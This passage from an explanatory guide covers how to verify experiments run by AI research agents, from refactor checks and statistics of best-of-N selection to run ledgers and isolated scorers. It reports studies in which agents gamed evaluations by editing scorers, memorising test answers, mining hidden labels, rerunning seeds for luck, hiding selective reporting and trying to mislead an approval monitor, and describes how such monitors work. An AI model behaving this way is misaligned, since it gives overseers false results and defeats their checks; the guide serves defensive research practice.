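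All these rates come from general software and from models older than the best ones at the end of 2026. Newer models may well break less. But more breakage could go unnoticed in research code, which has fewer tests. The only direct evidence here from research code is Trehan and Chopra's small trial, in which an agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. They also report that the coding agent often treated a long training time as an error to fix. A team can guard against that mistake by telling the agent how long a run should take.

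### Checking a refactor step by step

The team can run most of the following checks in minutes, without training a full model.

1. **Protect the tests and scoring files.** The agent can read these files but has no permission to change them. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise check that an agent has not modified any test files. If a refactor renames something that a test uses, the agent proposes a change to the test and a person approves it separately.

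2. **Save reference outputs.** Before the agent starts, the team runs the old code and saves what it produces at each stage: the first few hundred conversations after processing, the masked words, the loss on the first batch, and a set of answers with their marks. It should do this at least twice, to learn which outputs repeat exactly. Thillen and colleagues ran each project's tests five times for the same reason, because some tests pass or fail at random.

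3. **Compare the resolved settings.** A settings file contains only the values that someone typed in. The *resolved* settings are all the values the program actually uses, including the defaults of its libraries. Printing both lists and comparing them line by line would reveal the new learning-rate schedule in the table above before any training took place.

4. **Run the old and new code on the same inputs with the same seed.** This is a *differential test*. The inputs should include awkward cases as well as ordinary ones, such as a very long conversation, an empty reply and an answer written as "seven". A program can generate many more, as in the study by Dristi and Dwyer.

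5. **Compare each example.** An unchanged average can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and the new marking program turns 20 passes into failures and 20 failures into passes. The score is still 60.0, but 40 marks are different, and reading a few of them will probably reveal the cause.

6. **Check relations that must hold.** A *metamorphic test* changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, so it works even when nobody knows the right output. Adding a space to the end of a reply should not change its mark. Replacing a masked word in the training targets should leave the loss unchanged, provided that the text the model reads stays the same. These tests can also find faults that were already in the old code, which a comparison of old and new would miss.

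7. **Make one small change per commit.** The team runs the quick checks after each commit, so a failure points to a few lines instead of a week's work. Refactoring should also be kept apart from changes to the training method. Signed commits help to establish who made a change, but if one commit both tidies the data loader and adjusts the method, nobody can tell which edit moved the score.

The team should check the marking program most strictly, and can require the refactored version to give exactly the same mark as the old one on every answer collected so far. If a language model does the marking, its verdicts may vary between runs, so the team first has to measure how often the old version gives the same answer different marks.

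### How many runs it takes to show that nothing changed

Because scores vary randomly, training a few models with each version of the code and seeing whether the scores look similar is a poor test. Many teams would rely on it instead of these checks.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The standard deviation for each setup ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The models were already trained, so these figures don't include variation from training. Given these results, the 1.5 points in the invented example seems realistic.

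The variation remained even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the order of the calculations and which requests they process together. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, but one run went on to solve the task and the other failed.

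Now suppose the sycophancy team trains five baseline models with the old code and five with the new. The averages are 60.0 and 59.6. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.95. For samples this small, a 90% confidence interval extends 1.86 standard errors, or about 1.8 points, either side of the observed difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.4.

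An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference here, and an agent might report that the refactor "did not affect performance". But the test would have little chance of detecting a small effect, and a loss of two points would be more than half the improvement that the agents claim for their method.

An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence that the two versions are close. The team first chooses a margin, such as ±1 point, and accepts the versions as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference between their averages lies inside it. With five runs per version, an interval of ±1.8 points is too wide for that margin, even if the two averages are identical.

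The number of runs needed depends on the desired *power*, which here is the chance of passing the test when there is truly no difference. For 80% power:

runs per version ≈ 2 × 1.5² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 1² ≈ 39

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval, the 1.282 from the 80% power, and the 1 in the denominator is the margin. The team would need 78 training runs in total, almost twice as many as the agents used in their whole search. If the refactor shifted the score by half a point, which the margin allows, the same power would take about 111 runs per version. With a two-point margin and no true difference, about 10 runs per version would be enough, but a two-point shift is too large to ignore when the claimed gain is 3.2.

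Bjarnason and colleagues calculate a similar number, 36 runs per agent, for detecting a true improvement of one point with the same standard deviation and power. Failing to detect an improvement with that many runs, however, would not show that the two agents were equivalent. For either kind of test, the team should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the averages happen to agree biases the result, much as picking the best of many runs does.

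### Start with a fixed seed

Comparing old and new code with the same seed should come first because it removes most of the variation that makes the equivalence test take so much compute. If both versions produce identical batches, masks, losses and marks, the team has strong evidence within a few minutes that the experiment is unchanged. If they differ, the first stage where the outputs diverge shows where to look, which a half-point drop in the average score would not.

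An exact comparison can fail even though the refactor is sound. On some graphics processors, even two runs of the old code produce different outputs. The team can then run the old code several times and use the spread in its outputs as the tolerance for the new code. It should compare early outputs, such as the loss over the first few steps, because small differences grow as training continues.

A refactor may also use random numbers in a different order. If the new loader draws one extra random number before shuffling, the same seed produces a different sequence of conversations, and every later output changes. Saving the old order in a file and having both versions read it solves this. Giving each part of the program its own seed prevents the problem from recurring.

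If the refactor deliberately changes numerical precision or updates a library, the outputs can't reasonably be expected to match exactly. Comparing freely generated answers is misleading, because one changed word can alter the rest of a reply. A better test is to give both versions the same fixed text and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word.

The opposite failure, in which the outputs match but the experiment has changed, is more dangerous. A short comparison won't reveal a fault that appears only after 5,000 steps, or only when a crashed run restarts from a saved model. The test should include a restart and some steps from late in training. Even a refactor that preserves the experiment exactly will carry over any faults in the old code.

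Sometimes the team can't remove or explain a remaining difference. It could then run the full equivalence test, which takes 78 runs, but it usually takes fewer runs to stop comparing scores across versions and rerun both the baseline and the new method with the new code. Five runs of each, 10 in total, would give an interval of about ±1.8 points, narrow enough to distinguish a real gain of around three points from none. However, the team could no longer compare the new scores directly with its older results.

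## Pruning: accounting for the results that were dropped

Checking a refactor helps show that all 40 sycophancy runs tested what the team intended. The reported 63.2 is still hard to interpret, because it is the highest of 40 scores and the report leaves out the other 39. A reader needs to know why the agents left out the other scores, and how high the best of 40 would be if the method did nothing.

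### Which omissions are legitimate

A team can reasonably leave out a run that crashed before it produced a score, or one that trained on the wrong data file. Leaving out a run becomes selective reporting when its score influenced the decision and the report doesn't mention this. One test is whether the team would also have dropped the run if it had scored 66. It would have if it wrote the exclusion rule before the run started and applies the rule to every run, including the baseline's.

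Even dropping crashed runs can bias the results. If training on long conversations often runs out of memory, the runs that finish will mostly be those with short conversations, and their average won't represent the method as planned. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes example rules for research agents that address this problem. The agents must keep failures, including runs in which training broke down, and may not drop failed seeds. They must also combine scores by a policy fixed in advance and distinguish runs that used up their budget from runs that failed.

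A run that an agent stopped early because it looked poor is harder to judge. Stopping it saves computing, and few teams would want to forbid that, but the run was still an attempt. Suppose the 40 configurations are equally good and a run's early score predicts its final score well. If the agents stop the worse half and average the rest, they will get about 61.2 instead of 60.0, because the upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the middle. An account of the results should therefore count the stopped runs and include their scores when they were stopped and the rule used to stop them.

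Outliers are another difficult case. Suppose five runs of one configuration score 60.7, 61.3, 60.2, 61.1 and 55.2. They average 59.7, just below the baseline, but without the last run they average 60.8. If the agent finds a cause for the low score, such as a half-written data file, it can fairly exclude the run, provided it checks the other runs for the same fault. If it finds no cause, the 55.2 may be the most useful of the five results, since it suggests that the method sometimes fails badly. The report should include it, and can also give the average without it.

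An agent can also hide results just by tidying up. It may delete a *branch*, a separate line of work in version control, because the work led nowhere. Such branches tend to have poor scores, so deleting them tends to remove poor results even though the agent isn't selecting by score. Deleting a branch is safe once the team has saved its last commit and a list of its runs and scores somewhere else. Trained models take up most of the space, and the team can usually delete those from failed runs, since the runs can be counted without them.

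### How high the best of 40 runs gets by chance

If none of the 40 configurations has any effect, each score is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ = 60.0 and standard deviation σ = 1.5.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw lands less than z standard deviations above the mean. The best of N independent draws lands below that point only if all N of them do, and the probability of that is Φ(z)ᴺ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best draw, and averaging over that distribution gives

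average best of N = μ + k × σ, where k = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, and the integral runs over all values of z. The integral has no simple formula for large N, but a computer can evaluate it instantly.

| Runs tried (N) | k | Average best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 61.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 62.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 62.8 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 63.2 |
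| 100 | 2.51 | 63.8 |

If all 40 configurations are useless, the best score is on average 60.0 + 2.16 × 1.5, or about 63.2, which is what the agents reported. The best score would be 63.2 or higher 48% of the time. A single run would score that high only about once in 60 attempts, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 39 runs will judge the result as if it came from a single run.

The effect is already large after a few attempts. A researcher who tries five settings by hand can expect to gain 1.7 points from luck alone, and an agent that tries 100 overnight can expect to gain 3.8. Luck doesn't inflate the baseline's score in this way if the agents report its average. If they had run the baseline 40 times and reported the best run, it too would have scored about 63.2.

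If some of the configurations do work, the winner is probably better than average, but its score still exaggerates how much better. Suppose the true scores of the 40 configurations vary around 60.0 with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of the 1.5 points of noise. The best estimate of the true score of a configuration that scored 63.2 is then

60.0 + 3.2 × 1² / (1² + 1.5²) ≈ 61.0

Less than a third of the apparent gain is real in this case.

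Published gains are often about this small. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) looks at methods that improve an agent by repeatedly changing it and keeping the changes that score better. The median margin in that literature is 3.4 percentage points, and typical differences between methods are within the noise when each method is run only once.

### What fresh runs of the winner reveal

To find out whether the 63.2 was luck, the team can train configuration 17 again with new seeds. Selection can't inflate the new scores, because nobody chose these runs for their results. About 95% of the time, the average of five new runs will fall between 58.7 and 61.3 if the method does nothing, and between 61.9 and 64.5 if it adds 3.2 points.

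Suppose the new runs score 60.9, 58.4, 61.2, 59.6 and 60.4. Their average is 60.1, so almost none of the gain remains. This average should exclude the original 63.2, which would raise it to 60.6 and bring back part of the selection effect. The effect also returns if the team retrains several finalists and reports the best one. With five equally good finalists and five new runs of each, the highest of the five averages will be about 0.8 points too high.

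*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that redesigned parts of neural networks that solve physics equations. For one wave equation, each search was limited to 50 successful attempts and trained each design once. The researchers picked the design with the lowest error (0.00066) in conserving two quantities that should stay constant. When they retrained it ten times, the error averaged 0.0016, and even the best of the ten runs (0.00076) was worse than the original result.

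Moloshnikov and colleagues also retrained a design they had picked by a different measure. Its conservation error was 0.0014 in the search and averaged 0.0014 in the retraining, so selection seems to have inflated only the measure they used to select.

The improvement was real in both cases, because the original network's error averaged 0.165, about 100 times higher. But the paper's highlights give a 325-fold improvement, which compares the lucky run with a single baseline run that did worse than all ten later repeats. The abstract gives both that figure and the average improvement of more than 100-fold.

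Other gains aren't confirmed at all by further testing. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) records 5,024 runs of coding agents. Three modified versions of a small agent came first in their initial trials, then changed the score by −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points on new tasks. The researchers don't count even the third as an improvement, because its gain failed a test across code repositories.

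Training with new seeds tests the method but not model 17. Luck in training may have made that model less sycophantic than the others, and a team that needs only one good model could keep it after testing it on new questions. But the agents claim in their report that the *method* raises the score, and the team will rely on that claim when it trains the next model.

### When keeping the best result is reasonable

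*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measures how well it works to make several attempts and keep the best. Three agents, each paired with two language models, tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers ran each of the six pairings 52 times under identical settings, or 312 runs in total. They scored the results on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one.

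Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt. The researchers picked the best attempt by its score on separate evaluation data and used the hidden flights only to score the winner, so luck on the hidden flights did not affect the choice. But three attempts were too few to show reliably which agent was better. When they compared two pairings that used the same language model by the average of three runs each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

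Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five had trained on labelled data that the rules reserved for evaluation, and the other five had computed features from the batch of flights they were scoring. Removing all ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the differences between the pairings' averages. Keeping only the highest-scoring run, which was invalid, would have discarded all 302 valid results.

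The team should therefore check every run for broken rules before it picks a winner. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied the same two checks to every delivered program, read every hit and published the reasons for each verdict. They cleared seven programs this way. They also tried a simpler screen, which flagged runs that scored much higher in development than on the hidden flights. It would have excluded two valid runs and missed two that had trained on evaluation data. They report the main results under four exclusion rules, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice of rule.

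### How agents choose what to report

Some research systems select results by test score because of how their developers built them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects. The projects involved classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it in training.

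They took five candidate results from each of 20 projects, all ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a second set by reversing only the test scores, so the candidate that was best on training and validation now had the worst test score. A system that ignores test scores when choosing, as it should, would make the same choices from both sets. The table shows how often each system chose the best and worst candidates in 200 trials per set.

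| System and candidate chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Nearly half the time, The AI Scientist v2 chose a candidate whose only merit was its test score. The researchers found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. The component that picked the winner received the test scores, and a developer could prevent it from choosing by them by withholding them. Both systems date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current agents. The sycophancy agents could still make the same mistake if they can see scores on the final test questions.

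Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects, half of them with results selected this way. Given only the papers, the model caught 32% of the selective projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others, little better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67%, still missing a third, and wrongly flagged 27%. Across all four faults in the study, adding the logs and code raised its accuracy from 51% to 74%.

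Some selection leaves no discarded runs for a reviewer to find. In one experiment, The AI Scientist v2 had to choose four of 20 test sets. When it could see the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. A complete list of runs wouldn't reveal this bias, because the harder tests never ran. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four test sets on the list, whatever they were. A choice that looks like cherry-picking may therefore be an arbitrary default, but the report should explain it either way.

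Agents also use the results they keep to decide what to try next. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this using logs of existing runs. A language model extracted the agent's conclusions from each experiment, and the researchers compared them with the logged results. They could do this for 310 experiments in a *speedrun*, where agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and for 150 in chip design.

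In the speedrun, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed actually beat the run's best result so far, yet the agents built later experiments on 91% of them. In chip design, the figures were 29% and 52%. Of the 324 follow-up experiments in the speedrun, 194 started from a gain that was not real. The main reason was noise, since rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most configuration changes did.

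The agents also made the opposite mistake. In chip design, 20% of the experiments they read as showing no improvement had beaten the previous best. This is another reason to keep discarded results, because a later check may find something useful among them.

Prime Intellect, which runs the speedrun, accepts a new record only if the average over repeated runs passes a statistical significance test. This rule protects the published record, but an agent can still spend most of its time following up lucky runs.

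In a separate task on training small models, Shi and colleagues counted four instances of metric gaming by agents that used GPT models. In three of these, the agent exploited luck more directly by rerunning one recipe with different seeds and keeping the best score.

InnovationEval, which Owen published at Epoch AI in October 2026, provides a clearer example of selective reporting. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, its agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

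Sometimes a person asks the agent to leave results out. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) built SciIntBench, a set of 1,350 prompts that try to get a language model to help with research misconduct. Each scenario has five versions, ranging from the most open to the most covert. They found that newer models refuse more often but remain vulnerable to covert wording. A model that won't "hide the runs that contradict our hypothesis" might therefore still agree to "clean up the table so the trend is easier to see". The team shouldn't rely on the agent to refuse, and can instead keep a record that the agent can't alter.

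### The run ledger

A *run ledger* lists every run started, including failed and discarded ones, and cannot be edited by the agent. The program that launches runs should create each entry when the run starts, before there is a score that could influence whether the run is listed. Numbering the entries consecutively makes a missing one obvious. Part of the ledger for the sycophancy project might look like this.

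| Entry | Configuration and seed | Purpose | Outcome | Score | Excluded because |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 12, seed 1 | Search | Out of memory | None | Rule 1: no score |
| 14 | 12, seed 1 | Search | Finished | 60.7 | |
| 19 | 17, seed 1 | Search | Finished | 63.2 | |
| 27 | 24, seed 1 | Search | Finished | 61.9 | Rule 2: wrong data file |
| 28 | 24, seed 1 | Search | Finished | 59.1 | |
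| 47 | 17, seed 2 | Confirmation | Finished | 60.9 | |

The agent can propose an exclusion and give a reason, but the score stays in the list. In entry 27, the excluded score is higher than the one that replaced it, which suggests the team applied the rule without regard to the result. If every excluded run had a low score, a checker should ask why.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a ledger. Shi and colleagues examined 6,115 experiments in which agents trained small language models. The agents had recorded a lasting conclusion about only 37% of the experiments, so a summary based on those conclusions would leave out most of the work.

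The ledger needs to cover scoring as well as training. If the agents save and score ten versions of the model in each of 40 runs, they have up to 400 chances of a lucky result instead of 40. The chances are not independent, because versions from the same run resemble one another, but the best score will still tend to be higher. The team can also compare the ledger with the computing bill. If the listed runs account for only 300 of 380 hours of processor time, the ledger is probably missing something that ran.

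Once the report gives the number of attempts, readers can correct for selection themselves. With 40 attempts and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the best score would have to reach about 64.5 to count as evidence that any configuration works. The correction depends only on the number of attempts that produced a score, since the others couldn't have been selected as the best. Moloshnikov and colleagues logged failed attempts but counted only successful ones toward their budget of 50. That count is enough to correct for selection, but judging the system's reliability also requires the failures.

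### Deciding before the results are in

*Preregistration* means writing down the hypothesis, the measure, the number of runs, the exclusion rules and the planned analysis before seeing the results, in a dated document that nobody can change afterwards. For the sycophancy project, the agents could write a short plan after the search and before the confirmation runs:

- Claim: models trained with configuration 17 keep more correct answers under pressure than the baseline does.
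- Runs: five new seeds for configuration 17 and five for the baseline.
- Measure: the average score on held-out questions that nobody used in the search.
- Exclusions: runs that end without a score or use the wrong data file. The agents repeat these with the same seed.
- Decision: report a gain only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.

With a standard deviation of 1.5, the observed gain would have to exceed about 2.2 points to pass. A true gain of 3.2 points would usually pass, but a true gain of one point usually wouldn't. Reliably detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 runs of each.

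The agents can still follow a hunch at run 30 or invent a new measure halfway through, as long as the report labels the resulting findings as exploratory. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka include a table that marks each result as planned, exploratory or added later. The table lists their analysis of keeping the best attempt as retrospective because they decided on it after scoring the runs.

Preregistration works only if someone compares the plan with the report. FABBS's *Highlights from NASEM Workshop on Scientific Integrity* (2026) describes a talk by Simine Vazire, editor of *Psychological Science*. She said that preregistration has become more common in psychology since the field's reproducibility crisis began, but warned that transparency is not an automatic fix and must be paired with organised scepticism.

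An agent can write a plan in seconds, including one that fits results it has already seen. The ledger helps prevent this because a checker can compare each run's start time with the time the team locked the plan. If three runs of configuration 17 with new seeds started before that time, they were not confirmation runs, even if the plan lists them as such.

### Keeping everything without burying the reader

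The obvious objection is that nobody will read all this. The sycophancy project would have 56 ledger entries, each with a log of perhaps thousands of lines, and a report that described every crash could hide the main result.

But readers of the report don't need the ledger itself, only a summary of it:

> The agents started 46 search runs. Five crashed and one used the wrong data file, and the agents repeated all six. The 40 valid scores ranged from 56.8 to 63.2, with a median of 60.1. The best configuration averaged 60.1 over five new runs, compared with 59.9 for the baseline.

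This paragraph takes a few seconds to read and changes the conclusion completely. Even without its last sentence, the range would suggest noise around the baseline, because the worst run is as far below 60.0 as the best is above it.

A program should produce these figures from the ledger, so that the agent doesn't have to copy or choose them. The program's filters show what the summary leaves out. A filter needs an explanation if it removes a specific run, such as entry 31, instead of following a rule such as removing every run without a score. Anyone with the ledger can run the program again, or change a filter and see whether the conclusion still holds.

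The objection is stronger for full logs. Queen and colleagues' auditors missed errors when the evidence was scattered across separate files, so saving everything isn't enough. Reading everything also takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues needed a median of 652 calls to a language model to analyse a single run. A checker can start with the ledger, which fits on a page or two, and open the logs only for the winning run, the excluded runs and a few others picked at random.

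Complete records also save work for other teams. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* summarizes its 5,024 runs in a conclusion of a few paragraphs and releases the result of every run separately. Other teams can use the data to work out how many runs they need and to avoid repeating searches that have already failed.

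## Keeping the scoring out of the experimenter's hands

A run ledger shows how many scores the agents obtained, but it doesn't ensure that the scores are valid. If an agent can edit the marking program or read the final test questions, every score may be worthless even if the ledger lists all 40 runs correctly.

*Separation of duties* means dividing work so that whoever stands to gain from a result doesn't control the check on it. A company applies it by not letting the employee who orders goods approve the payment. In the sycophancy project, the agents that develop the training method wouldn't write the marking program, hold the test answers or record the scores.

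*Gates*, the checks that work must pass before moving on, can test for more than valid signatures. One gate might block a training run until a reviewer has approved the code, and another might keep a number out of the report until the ledger shows that a finished run produced it.

If agents can see or influence their own scores, the team needs both to isolate the scoring and to check the agents' work. Suppose the team moves the marking program and the final questions to another machine, which returns a score for each model. The agents can no longer change the marking, but they can still submit 40 models and keep the one that scored highest by luck, or train on a public dataset that contains the same questions. A gate that examines the training data would prevent the second of these, but only if the agents can't edit the gate's code.

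*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because the agents optimise directly for its score. If a language model does the scoring, it also has to be separate from the experimenter, with a different prompt and context and preferably from a different model family.

### Agents that keep their own score

An agent trusted to report its own score may game the evaluation. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a pilot in which an agent received 12 tasks from published scientific benchmarks, with the original papers, code and data, and tried to improve the results. It gamed the evaluation severely in five of them, for example by testing on a favourable part of the test set or changing the evaluation script. According to the paper, this does not necessarily show bad intent, because the original projects often lacked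 a clear metric or a fixed data split.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) directly tested separating scoring from the experimenter in *RewardHackingAgents*. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks under four arrangements and compared the scores the agents reported with scores from a trusted copy of the marking code. They used both scripts that deliberately attacked the evaluation and ordinary agents asked only to improve the score.

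| Arrangement | Scripted tampering with the scorer | Scripted use of test data | Ordinary agents' episodes with a false score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent can edit and read everything | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
| Trusted scorer outside the agent's reach | Never succeeded | Always succeeded | 0% |
| Training code can't read test data | Always succeeded | Never succeeded | 50% |
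| Both protections | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | 0% |

Each protection stopped only one of the two problems. The test data is still worth protecting even though the ordinary agents never tried to read it, because some agents in Lee and colleagues' longer projects did use held-out data. The 50% rate of scorer editing calls for caution too, since it comes from agents running on two small open models, though it was the same for both. Two agent designs each accounted for half the episodes, so one design may have edited the scorer every time and the other never.

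Moving the scorer out of the agent's reach added 25% to 31% to the ordinary agents' median running time. When the agent made no changes, both protections together added about 2%.

A scorer that agents can't edit may still let them memorise the answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write a program that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. Each agent did the task three times. The scoring script was read-only, but the agents developed and scored their programs on the same recordings. Codex reduced its average error to 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude, largely by storing answers to individual test items. Its three programs contained between 19 and 41 stored verse numbers, and Claude's contained none.

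For a second study, the researchers added a held-out test set and told the agents about it. They also removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The stored answers and the gap between the agents' scores both disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex's program was better at the main task, with an error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

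Isolating runs from one another is easy to forget. Agents in this project read the work of other runs through shared version control and left notes in persistent memory for "future runs". In the sycophancy project, an agent that was supposed to start fresh could learn from such a note which settings had done well on the final questions.

Some newer systems build in this separation. *MELD* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, keeps the test labels and scoring code outside the agents' workspace and restores the protected scoring files before each validation. But independent checks are still uncommon. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran the whole research loop by themselves. Only one, which predates agents based on language models, had an externally validated check inside that loop.

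### Nine agents and a remote scorer

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research without access to the test answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, which is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model makes mistakes, and a good method lets the strong model learn the task without learning those mistakes.

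On the main dataset, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score here is what the strong model gets when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

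Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. The researchers removed all labels from the sandboxes and kept important logs outside them so that no agent could delete the logs by accident. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR.

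The agents gamed the score anyway, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data that happened to correlate with right answers. Others tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest, or used the returned scores to work out hidden labels. On coding problems, agents got the answers without using the weak teacher or the strong student. When the researchers blocked one approach, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected gaming.

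Separation failed here because the agents could request as many scores as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from selecting methods that happened to score well on that data. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and gamed the score in the same ways.

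The researchers then tested the agents' ideas on data not used in the search. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design.

| Method | Chat (used in the search) | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not given separately | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

Even the 0.47 was about twice the human baseline on coding. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker in coding than in mathematics. Tests on harder questions from the same field would not have exposed all the gaming, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also passed them.

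The researchers tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the gain was so small because they used a simple way of getting judgements from the larger model. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original search. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have worked.

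### The safeguards in Anthropic's second study

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study with gates as well as a separate scorer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. Sycophancy was one of them. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and every attempt went through these steps:

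1. **Briefing.** The agent learns which benchmarks will count and how the untrained model scores on them. It sees no test questions, and nobody tells it which further benchmark the researchers have held out.

2. **Frozen description.** Before training, the agent writes a short paper on the method, its data and its settings. The system locks the text and later publishes it unchanged beside the result, so the agent can't adjust its reasoning to fit the score.

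3. **Code monitor.** Another Claude Opus 4.8 reads the actual code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, that copy answers from the agent or another leading model, or that generate data with a larger model. A further monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ materially or if the paper leaves out something needed to repeat the run.

4. **Approval of exact code.** Approval covers only the version that the monitor read. If the agent edits the code, it needs a new approval, and the evaluator won't score a method without one.

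5. **Separate evaluator.** The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and hands over the trained model. The evaluator asks the questions and returns only overall figures. This is safer than April's arrangement, in which agents submitted the answers themselves.

6. **Isolated held-out data.** The held-out benchmark belongs to a separate user account on the computer. The operating system prevents the agent's account from opening it, so nothing depends on the agent following an instruction.

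7. **Later scan.** After the run, a monitor reads the whole trajectory in pieces, including the agent's written reasoning, and rates each piece for suspicion from 1 to 5. If any piece rates 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews the full trajectory.

The scoring formula also makes gaming harder. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method has closed. Raising the invented sycophancy score from 60.0 to 63.2, for example, closes 8% of the gap to 100. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of the fractions across three to five benchmarks, multiplying them together and taking the cube root for three benchmarks, the fourth root for four, and so on. Fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.42 but a geometric mean of 0.26, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

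Agents can do very well on one benchmark without solving the problem behind it. When the researchers had a team of agents work against a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other tests of the same weakness, that method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

With the full set of benchmarks, the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. On the seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could try again throughout the run.

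### What the August safeguards caught and missed

The agents produced 1,601 methods, and the later scan identified cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

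The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

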